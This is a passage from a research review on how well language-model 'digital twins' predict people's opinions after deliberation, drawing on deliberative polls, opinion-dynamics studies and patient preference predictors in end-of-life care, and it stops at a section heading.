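In 2017, a panel of 471 South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. For each language model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had taken the first survey, choosing people so that the group matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent received one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

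The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
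| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Only Claude Haiku 5.5 started close enough to the panel that chance could explain the difference. Reading the summaries moved five models towards halting construction, while the panel moved slightly towards resuming it. After the discussion, most of the panel wanted to resume, but all six models had a majority for halting. The monologues again produced results fairly close to those of the debates.

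Many panel members changed their answers even though the panel's percentages stayed steady. In the first survey, 35.8% of the panel were undecided, but only 3.3% were after the final session. Counting the undecided as well, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. In a separate question that let the agents choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% of them did so before receiving any information, depending on the model.

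When the team told agents how their real person had answered the first survey, the final percentages moved to between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents adopted the side they were told. Of the agents given a side, 30% to 49% were given one that conflicted with their own answer after the summaries, and 88% to 100% of these ended on the side they were given. Predicting that nobody changes sides would do the same without a simulation.

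The team also showed each agent one argument against its position and varied only the label for who had made it. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was attributed to the agent itself, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label, which is awkward for a simulation of people learning from one another.

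Some of the mismatch may come from the setup. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had three days with experts and moderators. The agents also had a very thin record of only five facts. Where two groups of real respondents clearly differed before the information stage, the agents usually got the direction of the difference right, in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. All six models could also state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, yet their agents ended on the other side.

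### A pull from outside the conversation

If agents end up in the same place with or without company, something else must be moving them. Pokharel and Dantu tried to measure such a pull in the medical discussions mentioned earlier. Three copies of a model gave probabilities for the diseases that could explain a set of symptoms. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The fitted rule is:

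New opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

The anchor is a value that never appears in the conversation. In an invented example, two agents rate the importance of insects at 40 and 50, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.35. The table compares a model with an anchor of 70 to two classical models of opinion change. In DeGroot's model, people only average their views with those of others. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they also give weight to their own starting view.

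| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot (β = 0) | 40 and 50 | 42 and 48 | 43.2 and 46.8 | 45 and 45 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen (anchors at 40 and 50) | 40 and 50 | 42 and 48 | 42.5 and 47.5 | 42.7 and 47.3 |
| Hidden anchor at 70 | 40 and 50 | 52.5 and 55 | 59.1 and 59.8 | 70 and 70 |

In the two classical models, no opinion can leave the range from 40 to 50, but with the hidden anchor, both opinions leave it in the first round.

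The opinions alone are enough to work out the anchor. In the last row, the agent that starts at 40 rises by 12.5 in the first round. Its neighbour accounts for 2 of those points, and the pull of the anchor accounts for the other 10.5. In the next round, which starts from 52.5, the anchor accounts for a rise of about 6.1. The pull has weakened by about 4.4 over a distance of 12.5, so β is about 0.35. The pull would reach zero at 40 + 10.5/0.35 = 70, which is the anchor. Pokharel and Dantu estimated α, β and the anchors together by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to noisy data.

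The probability of the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above every starting value in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The pull was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's estimated anchors lay far outside the starting range, while the others' lay close to it. This would explain why the anchors clearly helped predict new runs only for Llama.

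If an opinion moves outside the starting range, averaging isn't the whole explanation, but the model prior isn't necessarily responsible. Three doctors who suspect the same disease for different reasons, for example, can sensibly become more confident after comparing notes. The anchor is only a quantity that makes the equation fit, and nobody has found it inside the model. The anchor wasn't simply the correct diagnosis, since Llama's groups chose the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

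In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, with starting views from strongly positive to strongly negative. A separate program scored how positive each message was. The scores were "largely consistent" with the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change for four of the five language models tested, all but Mistral Large.

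The two results may be compatible. He and colleagues chose a fictional person, Noah, so that the models would have no existing opinion of him. Their prompts also kept each agent's first message in view and told the agent to combine its opinions with those of others. Since the agents had no prior opinion and their instructions resembled the classical rule, we would expect something like the classical result. He and colleagues also judged the fit on the same conversations they used to estimate it, and the hidden-anchor model did well on that kind of test for all three of Pokharel and Dantu's models. Insects differ from Noah because a model has read a great deal about them.

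### Groups that start too similar

Citizens' assemblies, which resemble deliberative polls, provide another comparison. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents took up the topics of 12 real assemblies, alongside survey answers from 407 people who took part in those assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents repeated the survey without discussion, as a control. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the simulator, DelibSim.

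On a 0–4 scale for the quality of discussion, the agents scored 2.94 and people in a European deliberative poll scored 2.98. But the agents' opinions started much closer together, with an average distance between two participants' survey answers of 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people. Discussion reduced the distance by 1.2 for people and increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 for agents. Because the agents had no personas, copies of one model could be expected to give similar answers, but the distance was only about 9.5 even in groups that mixed several companies' models.

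The main outcome measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, is higher when people agree about the policies to the same degree that they agree about the underlying considerations, so people who disagree on both can still score high. If two people's considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. In the simulations, it rose by 0.03 when the prompt explained how to deliberate well, and it fell on some ethically contested topics, such as a local policy on begging.

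In a pilot with 60 discussions, the agents were given value profiles based on real participants' answers. This raised the average distance to 27.7, higher than among people, but didn't improve the index. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings moved no closer together. In the human assemblies, agreement rose on both, and more on the rankings. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but if the pattern holds, a simulated group may take in new reasons without changing its conclusions the way people would.

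### From groups to individuals

Most of these scores describe groups, so they give little information about any one person. If 59 of 100 people want to resume construction and only 44 of their twins do, at least 15 twins are wrong. But if 59 of the twins also want to resume, anywhere from 0 to 82 could be wrong, since the errors could cancel out. The Shin-Kori data can't show how many were wrong, because the committee released individual records only for the first survey. Nobody outside it can check which panel members changed their minds.

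In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the individual answers that the poll lacks. They put 2,788 Americans in groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, wrote a public post, chatted for four minutes with each of the others in turn, and gave a private opinion again. Each twin received the person's demographics, first opinion with its explanation, and first post.

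The twins agreed with one another too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B. After the team fine-tuned the model on other groups' discussions, it fell by 0.06 among the twins. One participant wrote that billionaires own the major news organizations and that they can't be trusted, and still called the organizations very biased in the last round. Before fine-tuning, this person's twin had "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

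The twins' errors were larger when they continued from their own simulated conversations than when they were given the real messages. This is some direct evidence for simulation drift, which Pohl and colleagues had predicted from a single round.

Chuang and colleagues also found that twins moved towards their first partner's opinion more strongly than people did. This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the Korean agents, who discounted what other participants said. But a twin that drifts towards the middle of the scale will also appear to follow its partner. If the twin starts at 1, nearly any partner is closer to the middle. A sealed monologue with the DEBATE groups would show how much of the movement the partners caused.

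### Tracing a change of view to an argument

In an ordinary simulation, a twin's view changes inside the language model, and nobody can say which argument changed it. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, moved the updating of views out of the model. Their system extracts the arguments from each message, gives each a strength from 0 to 1, sets aside near-duplicates, and calculates the agent's view with a fixed rule. The language model then only writes a reply that expresses this view.

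L = sum of ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

View = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Arguments in favour count as positive and arguments against as negative, so the view runs from −1 to 1. An argument's weight is called "anchoring" if the agent starts with it and "uptake" if the agent hears it later. Suppose an agent starts with one argument for protecting insects, with a strength of 0.8 and an anchoring of 0.7, which gives a view of 0.22. It then hears two arguments against, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. If uptake is 0.4, the first lowers its view to 0.08 and the second to about −0.01. If uptake is 0.1, the view is still 0.16 after both. A researcher can trace each change in the view to a particular argument.

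Because the researchers chose the rule, this record explains the simulation, not the person. To test whether the rule also fits people, Yang and colleagues started from the real first opinions of 2,495 of the DEBATE participants and replayed the messages each had received. On the scale from −1 to 1, the typical error in the predicted final opinion was 0.466. Predicting that nobody would change their opinion gave an error of 0.489, so tracking the arguments reduced the error by about 5%.

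More than half the participants, 1,379 people, gave the same private opinion before and after. When the arguments favored one side, 542 people moved toward it and 400, about two in five of those who changed their opinion, moved away from it. The rule might have misclassified the arguments, or those 400 people might have disliked whoever made them.

With high uptake, the rule has an error of 0.395 for people who followed the arguments, compared with 0.718 for predicting no change. But the team could sort people into these groups only after seeing their final opinions. To use the rule for the woman, a researcher would have to know in advance whether she tends to follow arguments, resist them or ignore them, and her record contains little evidence of that.

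## Methods that try to restore the person's share

Several teams have tried to make predictions depend more on the person, by improving the record, training the model on human answers, or correcting the twins' answers afterwards. Nobody has finished the month of study, so a method can help predict the woman's reflective view only if it works on a question that no human has answered.

### Records closer to the question

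The simplest remedy is to ask people more questions about the subject. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested this on attitudes to retirement, using French, German and Spanish respondents from a long-running survey of Europeans aged 50 and over. One set of twins had seven demographic facts about each person, and the other also had the person's answers to about 175 survey questions on health, work, money and social life. The survey's privacy rules excluded commercial models, so they used a small open one, Qwen 3 14B.

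The longer record brought the overall pattern of answers closer to the real one on 12 of 15 questions and reduced the error by an average of 29% per question. It also improved predictions of individuals' answers. The table shows how those predictions correlate with people's real answers on the three numerical questions. The last column is for an ordinary statistical model that learned from other people's answers to the same question.

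| | Demographics | With 175 answers | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The team removed only the target question from each record, so closely related questions stayed in and may have helped.

The twins still made some familiar errors, such as missing extreme answers. When asked what €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest, the demographic twins almost always gave the correct €2,420, unlike the real respondents, and the longer record only partly fixed this. On a question about financial risk, the twins with the longer record never answered "don't know", an answer the woman might well give after a month of reading about insects.

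This remedy doesn't need human answers to the target question, but someone has to guess which other questions are related to it. For the woman, they could start with questions about factory farming, pest control and whether fish feel pain. Her answers would probably reveal more about her present view than about how study would change it.

A record can also include the person's reactions to similar material. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten short messages meant to help them quit. A language model acting as each smoker's "digital twin" received a profile of the smoker and seven of the messages with the smoker's ratings, then predicted the ratings of the other three. The best twins chose the exact rating on a five-point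 scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smokers were rating. Language models without the smoker's own ratings reached at most 39%, and standard statistical models based on personal characteristics at most 38%.

Some of this gain may come from people's general rating habits. Someone who calls seven messages very good will probably say the same of the eighth, and a rule that repeats each person's most common rating would predict that without a language model. The study doesn't report a comparison with such a rule.

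The design still looks promising for reflective views, because models in the reading experiments couldn't predict which arguments a person would find convincing. A researcher could have the woman rate seven short arguments about animal minds and then test whether a model predicts her ratings of three more. However, the quit-smoking messages were all fairly alike, since each drew on one of two methods for coping with cravings, while a month of reading would include material unlike anything she had rated. She might also rate an argument highly without changing her opinion.

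### Why fine-tuning helps in one study and hurts in another

Fine-tuning produced opposite results in two of the largest studies. In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers and had it predict the new ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* compares the model before and after:

| | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people | 63% | 93% |
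| Person-by-item signal recovered (percentage points of the variation in deviations) | 4.31 | 1.71 |
| Correlation between the model's and people's average answers | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The answers became almost as varied as people's, but they matched the right people less often. In the study by Park and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a smaller model with interviews and survey answers from 69.0% to 75.2%.

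The two results are compatible because Park's model had learned from other participants' answers to the target questions, which show how parts of a person's record relate to those answers. Peng's model had learned only from answers to older questions. From these it could learn how widely people's answers usually vary, but not who would give high or low answers to the new questions.

Suppose two people answer 30 and 70, and their untuned twins answer 48 and 52. If the tuned twins answer 65 and 35, their spread is much closer to that of the real answers, but each twin is further from the person it represents.

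Extra spread can increase errors even when the twins rank people no worse than before. Suppose the twins' averages are right and their answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's. Their typical error is 1.07 human standard deviations if their answers have 63% of the human spread, and rises to 1.22 if they have 93%. Predicting the human average for everyone would give an error of 1.

Another fine-tuned model complicates this explanation. When Toubia and colleagues lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on records from 500 members of their panel, its recovery of the person-by-item signal for the remaining members fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points. *Item-Mean Surrogates* describes the 500 training records as labelled, which suggests that they included answers to the target questions. If so, training on such answers isn't enough by itself, and the amount or method of training also matters.

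Only Peng's kind of fine-tuning is possible for the insect question today, and the mega-study gives no reason to expect that it would help.

### Borrowing the links between questions

A twin might be wrong about a person's answers and still be roughly right about which answers go together. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, use this to correct twins on questions that nobody has answered. The main version of their method has four steps:

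1. People answer a set of reference questions, but not the target question.
2. Their twins answer the reference questions and the target question.
3. Using only the twins' answers, a regression learns how to predict the target answer from the reference answers.
4. The researcher puts each person's real reference answers into the same regression, and the result is the prediction for that person.

The best version overall was ridge regression, which chooses a weight βⱼ for each reference question j. The weights are those that minimize:

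Average of (twin's target answer − Σ βⱼ × twin's reference answer j)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

Predicted target answer = Σ βⱼ × person's real reference answer j

The term with λ discourages large weights. Answers are in standard units, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Suppose a regression across the twins predicts concern for insects as 0.5 times concern for farm animals plus 0.2 times support for limits on pesticides. The woman's real answers to those two questions are 1 below average and 0.5 above average, so her predicted concern for insects is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4, a little below average. Her own twin may have answered +0.6, perhaps because of her politics, but that answer is only one of hundreds used to fit the regression. In practice, the weights should be spread over many reference questions, because any single human answer is very noisy.

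Fan and colleagues first tried this on film ratings by 500 people. The twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding more of each person's real ratings to the prompt raised this to 0.406, while using those same ratings in the ridge regression raised it to 0.516. The language model evidently made poor use of the ratings in its prompt.

They then tested 13 sets of twins for the Twin-2K-500 panel, built with different models and prompts. The best of ten correction methods raised the correlation for every set, by 11% to 417%. The largest gain was for the model that Toubia's team had fine-tuned. Correction took its predictions from the worst of the 13 sets, with a correlation of 0.058, to the best, at 0.299. Fine-tuning seems to have taught that model something about how people's answers are related, even though its direct predictions for particular people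 were nearly useless. A correlation of 0.3 is still low, and corresponds to about 9% of the variation between people on a typical question.

The method works only if the twins have what Fan and colleagues call transferable structure, meaning that the links between the twins' answers to different questions also hold among people. The team found that the main patterns in twins' and people's answers overlapped more than expected by chance. But nobody can check whether the links hold for a new question until people have answered it. In the team's analysis, part of the prediction error comes from noise, which shrinks with more people, more reference questions and more repeated answers from each twin. The rest comes from differences between the twins' links and people's, and more simulation doesn't reduce this part of the error.

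One likely difference is that the twins exaggerate the link between politics and other attitudes. If the twins' views of insects follow their party too closely, the regression will give party too much weight, and the correction will apply the stereotype to the woman's real answers.

The correction also doesn't predict what the average person would say, only how far above or below average the woman is. The scores above are correlations, so they don't reflect errors in the average. A separate version of SYN-DIGITS corrects whole groups by giving some twins more weight than others until the group matches known survey results on the reference questions. It also adds dummy respondents who always choose the same option. About a quarter of people gave the film *Toy Story* five stars, but none of the original twins did. The corrected group included five-star ratings. Across two datasets, this version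 reduced the error in the distribution of answers by 46% to 57%.

A researcher could already apply the individual version to the woman's reflective view. The researcher would record each twin's conclusion after a simulated month of study, fit the regression to predict those conclusions from real people's answers, and then apply it to the woman's own answers. But the tests covered only films and survey questions on which people already had a view. In the reading experiments, some models relied on generalizations about who changes their mind that didn't hold for the real participants. If the twins are wrong about what sort of person a month of study persuades, the corrected prediction will be wrong too.

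### How many people could twins replace?

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) evaluates twins by how many human participants they save rather than by whether they resemble people. It calls this criterion statistical substitutability. Twins meet it for a particular quantity, such as an average or the effect of an experiment, if a study with fewer people plus the twins is at least as precise as the full human study and still gives valid results.

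The method behind this, prediction-powered inference, uses a small group of real people to correct a large group of twins:

Estimate = λ × average of all twins + average of (person − λ × that person's twin)

The second average covers only the people who gave real answers, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the twins count. Suppose 1,000 twins rate the importance of insects at 62 on average. A hundred people finish the month and give an average rating of 50, while a separate set of twins built for them averages 61. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (50 − 61) = 51.

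The correction removes most of the twins' bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the twins' answers help predict individuals' answers. Even with unlimited twins, the variance can fall by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. For experiments, Wang and colleagues calculate ρ within each condition, so that predicting the average effect doesn't increase it.

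When the criterion was applied to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028, and only two correlations were above 0.1. In one experiment, different wordings of the same choice had similar average effects on people and twins (0.76 and 0.94 standard deviations), but the correlation was 0.003. The twins therefore gave almost no information about which people would answer higher or lower than others who had read the same wording. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Even there, the variance could fall by at most 6.7%.

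Wang and colleagues then imagined a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. The twins could make up the missing 10% only if ρ² were above 0.1, which requires a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments had a high enough correlation, and in simulations at the studies' actual sizes, the twins failed to make up the shortfall in all 500 attempts for each experiment.

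Many of these experiments had little to do with the records, so the team added a more favourable test, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party sees them. Party membership clearly matters here, and the twins' prompts included it. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance among the models compared was 6.9%. Real answers were much better at correcting averages. Using 500 of them reduced the gap between GPT-4.1-mini's estimates and the original human results from 46.6 points to 3.5.

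Although the criterion concerns groups, it helps show what we could learn from the first hundred people to finish the month. Their answers would largely settle the average reflective view and the 12-point gap in the earlier illustration. They would also give a first estimate of how well twins distinguish between people. If the correlation measuring this were 0.03, the best prediction for the woman would be close to the average of the hundred, whether or not it used her twin.

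### A limit on the error for a new question

If nobody has answered a question, a simulation's errors on other questions can at least suggest how wrong its answer might be. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) turns this into a formal method. For each question in a large set, the method compares the simulated answers with those of a sample of people. Because the sample may be small, it calculates a range of plausible results for the whole population and records the largest error consistent with that range. It then ranks the questions by this error.

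The simplest version uses the error at the 95th percentile of the ranking as a limit meant to cover 90% of new questions. If that error is 0.3, the error on a new question should be below 0.3 at least 90% of the time. The formal guarantee is weaker because it accounts for the limited number of questions tested. With 1,000 tested questions, the formula guarantees only about 55% coverage, at 95% confidence. The real coverage is probably better than this worst case, and more human answers per question allow a tighter version.

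The method makes no assumption about how the simulator works, but it does assume that the new question and the tested ones were all drawn at random from the same pool. A new question about taxes might belong with a thousand old survey questions, but a question about what people would think of insects after a month of study doesn't, so a limit based on ordinary surveys doesn't apply to it. To get a relevant limit, a team would need many topics that people had actually studied before answering, perhaps from deliberative polls. Even that limit would apply to the pattern of answers in a population, and the error for the woman herself could be much larger.

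### What is left for distant questions

A researcher who has to estimate the woman's reflective view can report a range. For example, five models could each simulate the month with four orders of reading, which gives 20 predictions. If the predictions run from 48 to 79, reporting only the average of 62 would leave out the main result, which is how much they vary.

If the order of reading strongly affects every model's prediction, the woman may have no single reflective view, or the models may be more sensitive to order than she is. The 20 predictions can't show which explanation is right. The range of predictions is also not a confidence interval, because the models may share a bias and her real conclusion could easily lie outside the range.

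Another option is to abstain. Researchers can't rely on a twin to answer "don't know", so they should set a rule for abstaining outside the model, before anyone sees the prediction. One reasonable rule would be to give a personal prediction only if the twin beats the average human answer on the closest questions that people have answered, and the person's record leads to a different conclusion from the records of strangers. On present evidence, this would exclude most predictions about long reflection. Someone who has to make a decision could still use an estimate for people in general, labelled as one.

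The last option is to ask the woman herself. People's own earlier answers are a much better guide than their twins, but, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* notes, no earlier answer exists for a question the person was never asked. The woman can give her present view in a minute, but she can't report today what she would conclude in a month. She could spend an evening reading two articles about bees, though, and then answer again. That would replace the first part of the simulation with something she really did, and it would give the model one real example of her changing her mind or keeping her view.

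## Whether a prediction completed by the model can speak for the person

A researcher can still ask the woman what she thinks, but doctors often have to decide for patients who can no longer answer. Ethicists have argued for almost twenty years about how much a computer's prediction should count in those decisions.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

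Under the standard of substituted judgment, whoever decides for S should choose what she would choose if she could. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe this as usually the second of three steps. The deciders first follow any instructions the patient gave earlier. If there are none, they try to infer her preference from her values and past choices, and if they know nothing about those, they do what would benefit her most. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make key decisions when they are needed, and most people never write instructions, so relatives usually have to infer what the patient would choose.

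### How accurately relatives predict

To test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe a scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, to a patient who can still decide, and ask whether she would want treatment. A relative separately predicts her answer. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 of these studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies included 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. Relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned.

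The evidence is mixed on whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand improves accuracy. It didn't in that review, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy. Across the studies of brain disease that the paper lists, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

As with digital twins, these percentages need to be compared with a baseline that ignores who the person is. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built one from opinion surveys. Their rule predicts that any patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right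 in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, were right in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, and the team had to interpret vague phrases such as "unlikely" to apply the rule.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013), a study of stroke scenarios, suggests why. Patients and surrogates agreed 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was only between −0.02 and 0.18. The surrogates were usually right because most patients gave the same answer, but the surrogates could hardly tell which patients would answer differently. Digital twins had the same weakness in the mega-study.

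Relatives also project their own wishes onto the patient. In several studies from 2001 to 2005, including one by Angela Fagerlin and colleagues, surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their decisions than the patients' preferences did. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would.

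Projection is sometimes reasonable, since couples often share values and a woman with no other information can reasonably assume that her husband thinks as she does. But the relative's own view then fills the gaps, as the model prior does in a twin, and the doctor and the relative may not notice how much of the answer came from it.

### Predictors built from other people's answers

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a computer tool, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and link their answers to characteristics such as age, sex and religion. The tool would then estimate what a patient with the same characteristics would want. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler imagined three uses for it. It could inform the discussion, set a default that holds unless a relative objects, or set a stronger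 default that only a compelling reason can override.

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin objected that an accurate guess isn't enough to respect S's autonomy. On the strong version of this view, people who decide for her should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have taken into account herself. Suppose 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding. The figure may be a good guide to what she would say, but it was never one of her reasons. She might have refused because she dreaded being dependent, or accepted because of her faith.

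Earp and colleagues designed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, blog posts and social media, along with health records and any questionnaires about treatment. Relatives and doctors could then question the resulting "digital psychological twin". Earp and colleagues argue that, with enough personal material, the patient wouldn't need to resemble other people of a similar background.

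That last claim holds only if the material bears on the decision. If S wrote mostly about work and holidays, the P4's answer about tube feeding would come mainly from what the model had learned from other people, and the objection about her reasons would apply to it as much as to the survey tool. It might apply more strongly, because a survey records what real people say they would want in her situation, whereas the model's prior also depends on who writes about tube feeding online and which replies raters preferred during post-training. One version of the P4 would partly avoid this by starting from a model trained on population surveys, which should give it a better prior, but that prior would still come from other people.

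John and Sharadin also object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp's team replies that this sets a higher standard for machines than for relatives. If S's husband correctly reports what she told him last month, nobody requires him to understand why she felt that way. This is a good reply when S did tell someone, or wrote something that reveals her wishes. But if her husband didn't know what she wanted and gave his own preference, we would object to calling it her decision, however confident he sounded. The same objection applies to a P4 that relies mainly on its prior.

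Patients may also care about how others work out their wishes. Someone might not want a computer to infer her wishes about treatment from her old posts, even if it would get them right. Proponents suggest asking for consent in advance. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a preference predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Consent is a good argument even if most of the prediction comes from the prior, because a patient can hand a decision to a tool as she can to a cousin, but she would have to know what she was agreeing to. The survey came before the P4 proposal, so it can't show how many people would accept a tool whose predictions are presented as based on their own writing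 but often aren't.

### What has been tested

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the closest thing to a tested prototype. It trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the European survey of older people also used by Garzón's team. The first model used demographics, the second used facts likely to be in a health record, and the third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy.

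These are statistical models that learned from other people's answers about resuscitation, not language models trained on one patient's writing, so the result supports the survey approach more than the P4. The 70.6% should also be compared with a baseline that uses no information about the person, since most participants may have given the same answer.

Some studies have tested whether language models can predict treatment choices, but with artificial patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients and predicted 20 more. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* describes a similar test on kidney transplants, with 605 patients generated by a statistical model of real patients' choices. A patient generated by a formula is presumably easier to predict than a real one, who may have reasons that the formula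 leaves out.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a P4 in the original sense. In April 2026, its proponents wrote that they were still working on a detailed prototype.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, considers two cases and argues that the idea fails whatever the patient has left behind. A P4 is supposed to be accurate, and it is meant to improve on the survey tool by resting on the patient's own values.

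In the first case, the patient's messages and records contain evidence relevant to the decision, such as a conversation with her sister about life support. The P4 may then give the right answer, but the family could read the conversation instead. They would see details that fine-tuning removes, such as the date, whom she was talking to, and whether she was joking. Marchegiani compares the P4 to a game of broken telephone.

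In the second case, no such evidence exists, and the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It might have learned, for example, that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if the pattern is real and the guess is right, the prediction doesn't rest on the patient's values, so the P4 is again working as a population tool. It is also more misleading than the survey tool, which is openly statistical, because it answers in the patient's style and the family usually can't tell whether the answer came from her messages or from the base model.

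This second half of the argument gets stronger as more of the prediction comes from the model's prior. Peng and colleagues worried about the same illusion of personalization in consumer research, but a family deciding about life support has much more to lose from it.

The first half is weaker, because many records fall in between. S might never have mentioned a feeding tube but have written hundreds of messages about her grandmother's decline, her dislike of accepting help, and her religion. Marchegiani counts such material as relevant and would leave its interpretation to the family. But relatives are poor at such inferences, and a model might combine many weak clues better than they can. There is a little evidence for this, since Park and colleagues' interviews helped slightly even with survey questions whose answers they didn't contain, though not with the economic games. So a P4 could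 add something in these intermediate cases, but probably not much.

Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages and records for passages that bear on the decision and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would still have to weigh them. If the search found nothing, they would know they had no personal evidence, which they might not realize if they used a P4.

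The same tool would be useful for the woman. If asked for everything in her record that relates to insects, it would return almost nothing, which would reflect the record more accurately than a twin's paragraph about bees written in her style.

### The proponents' reply

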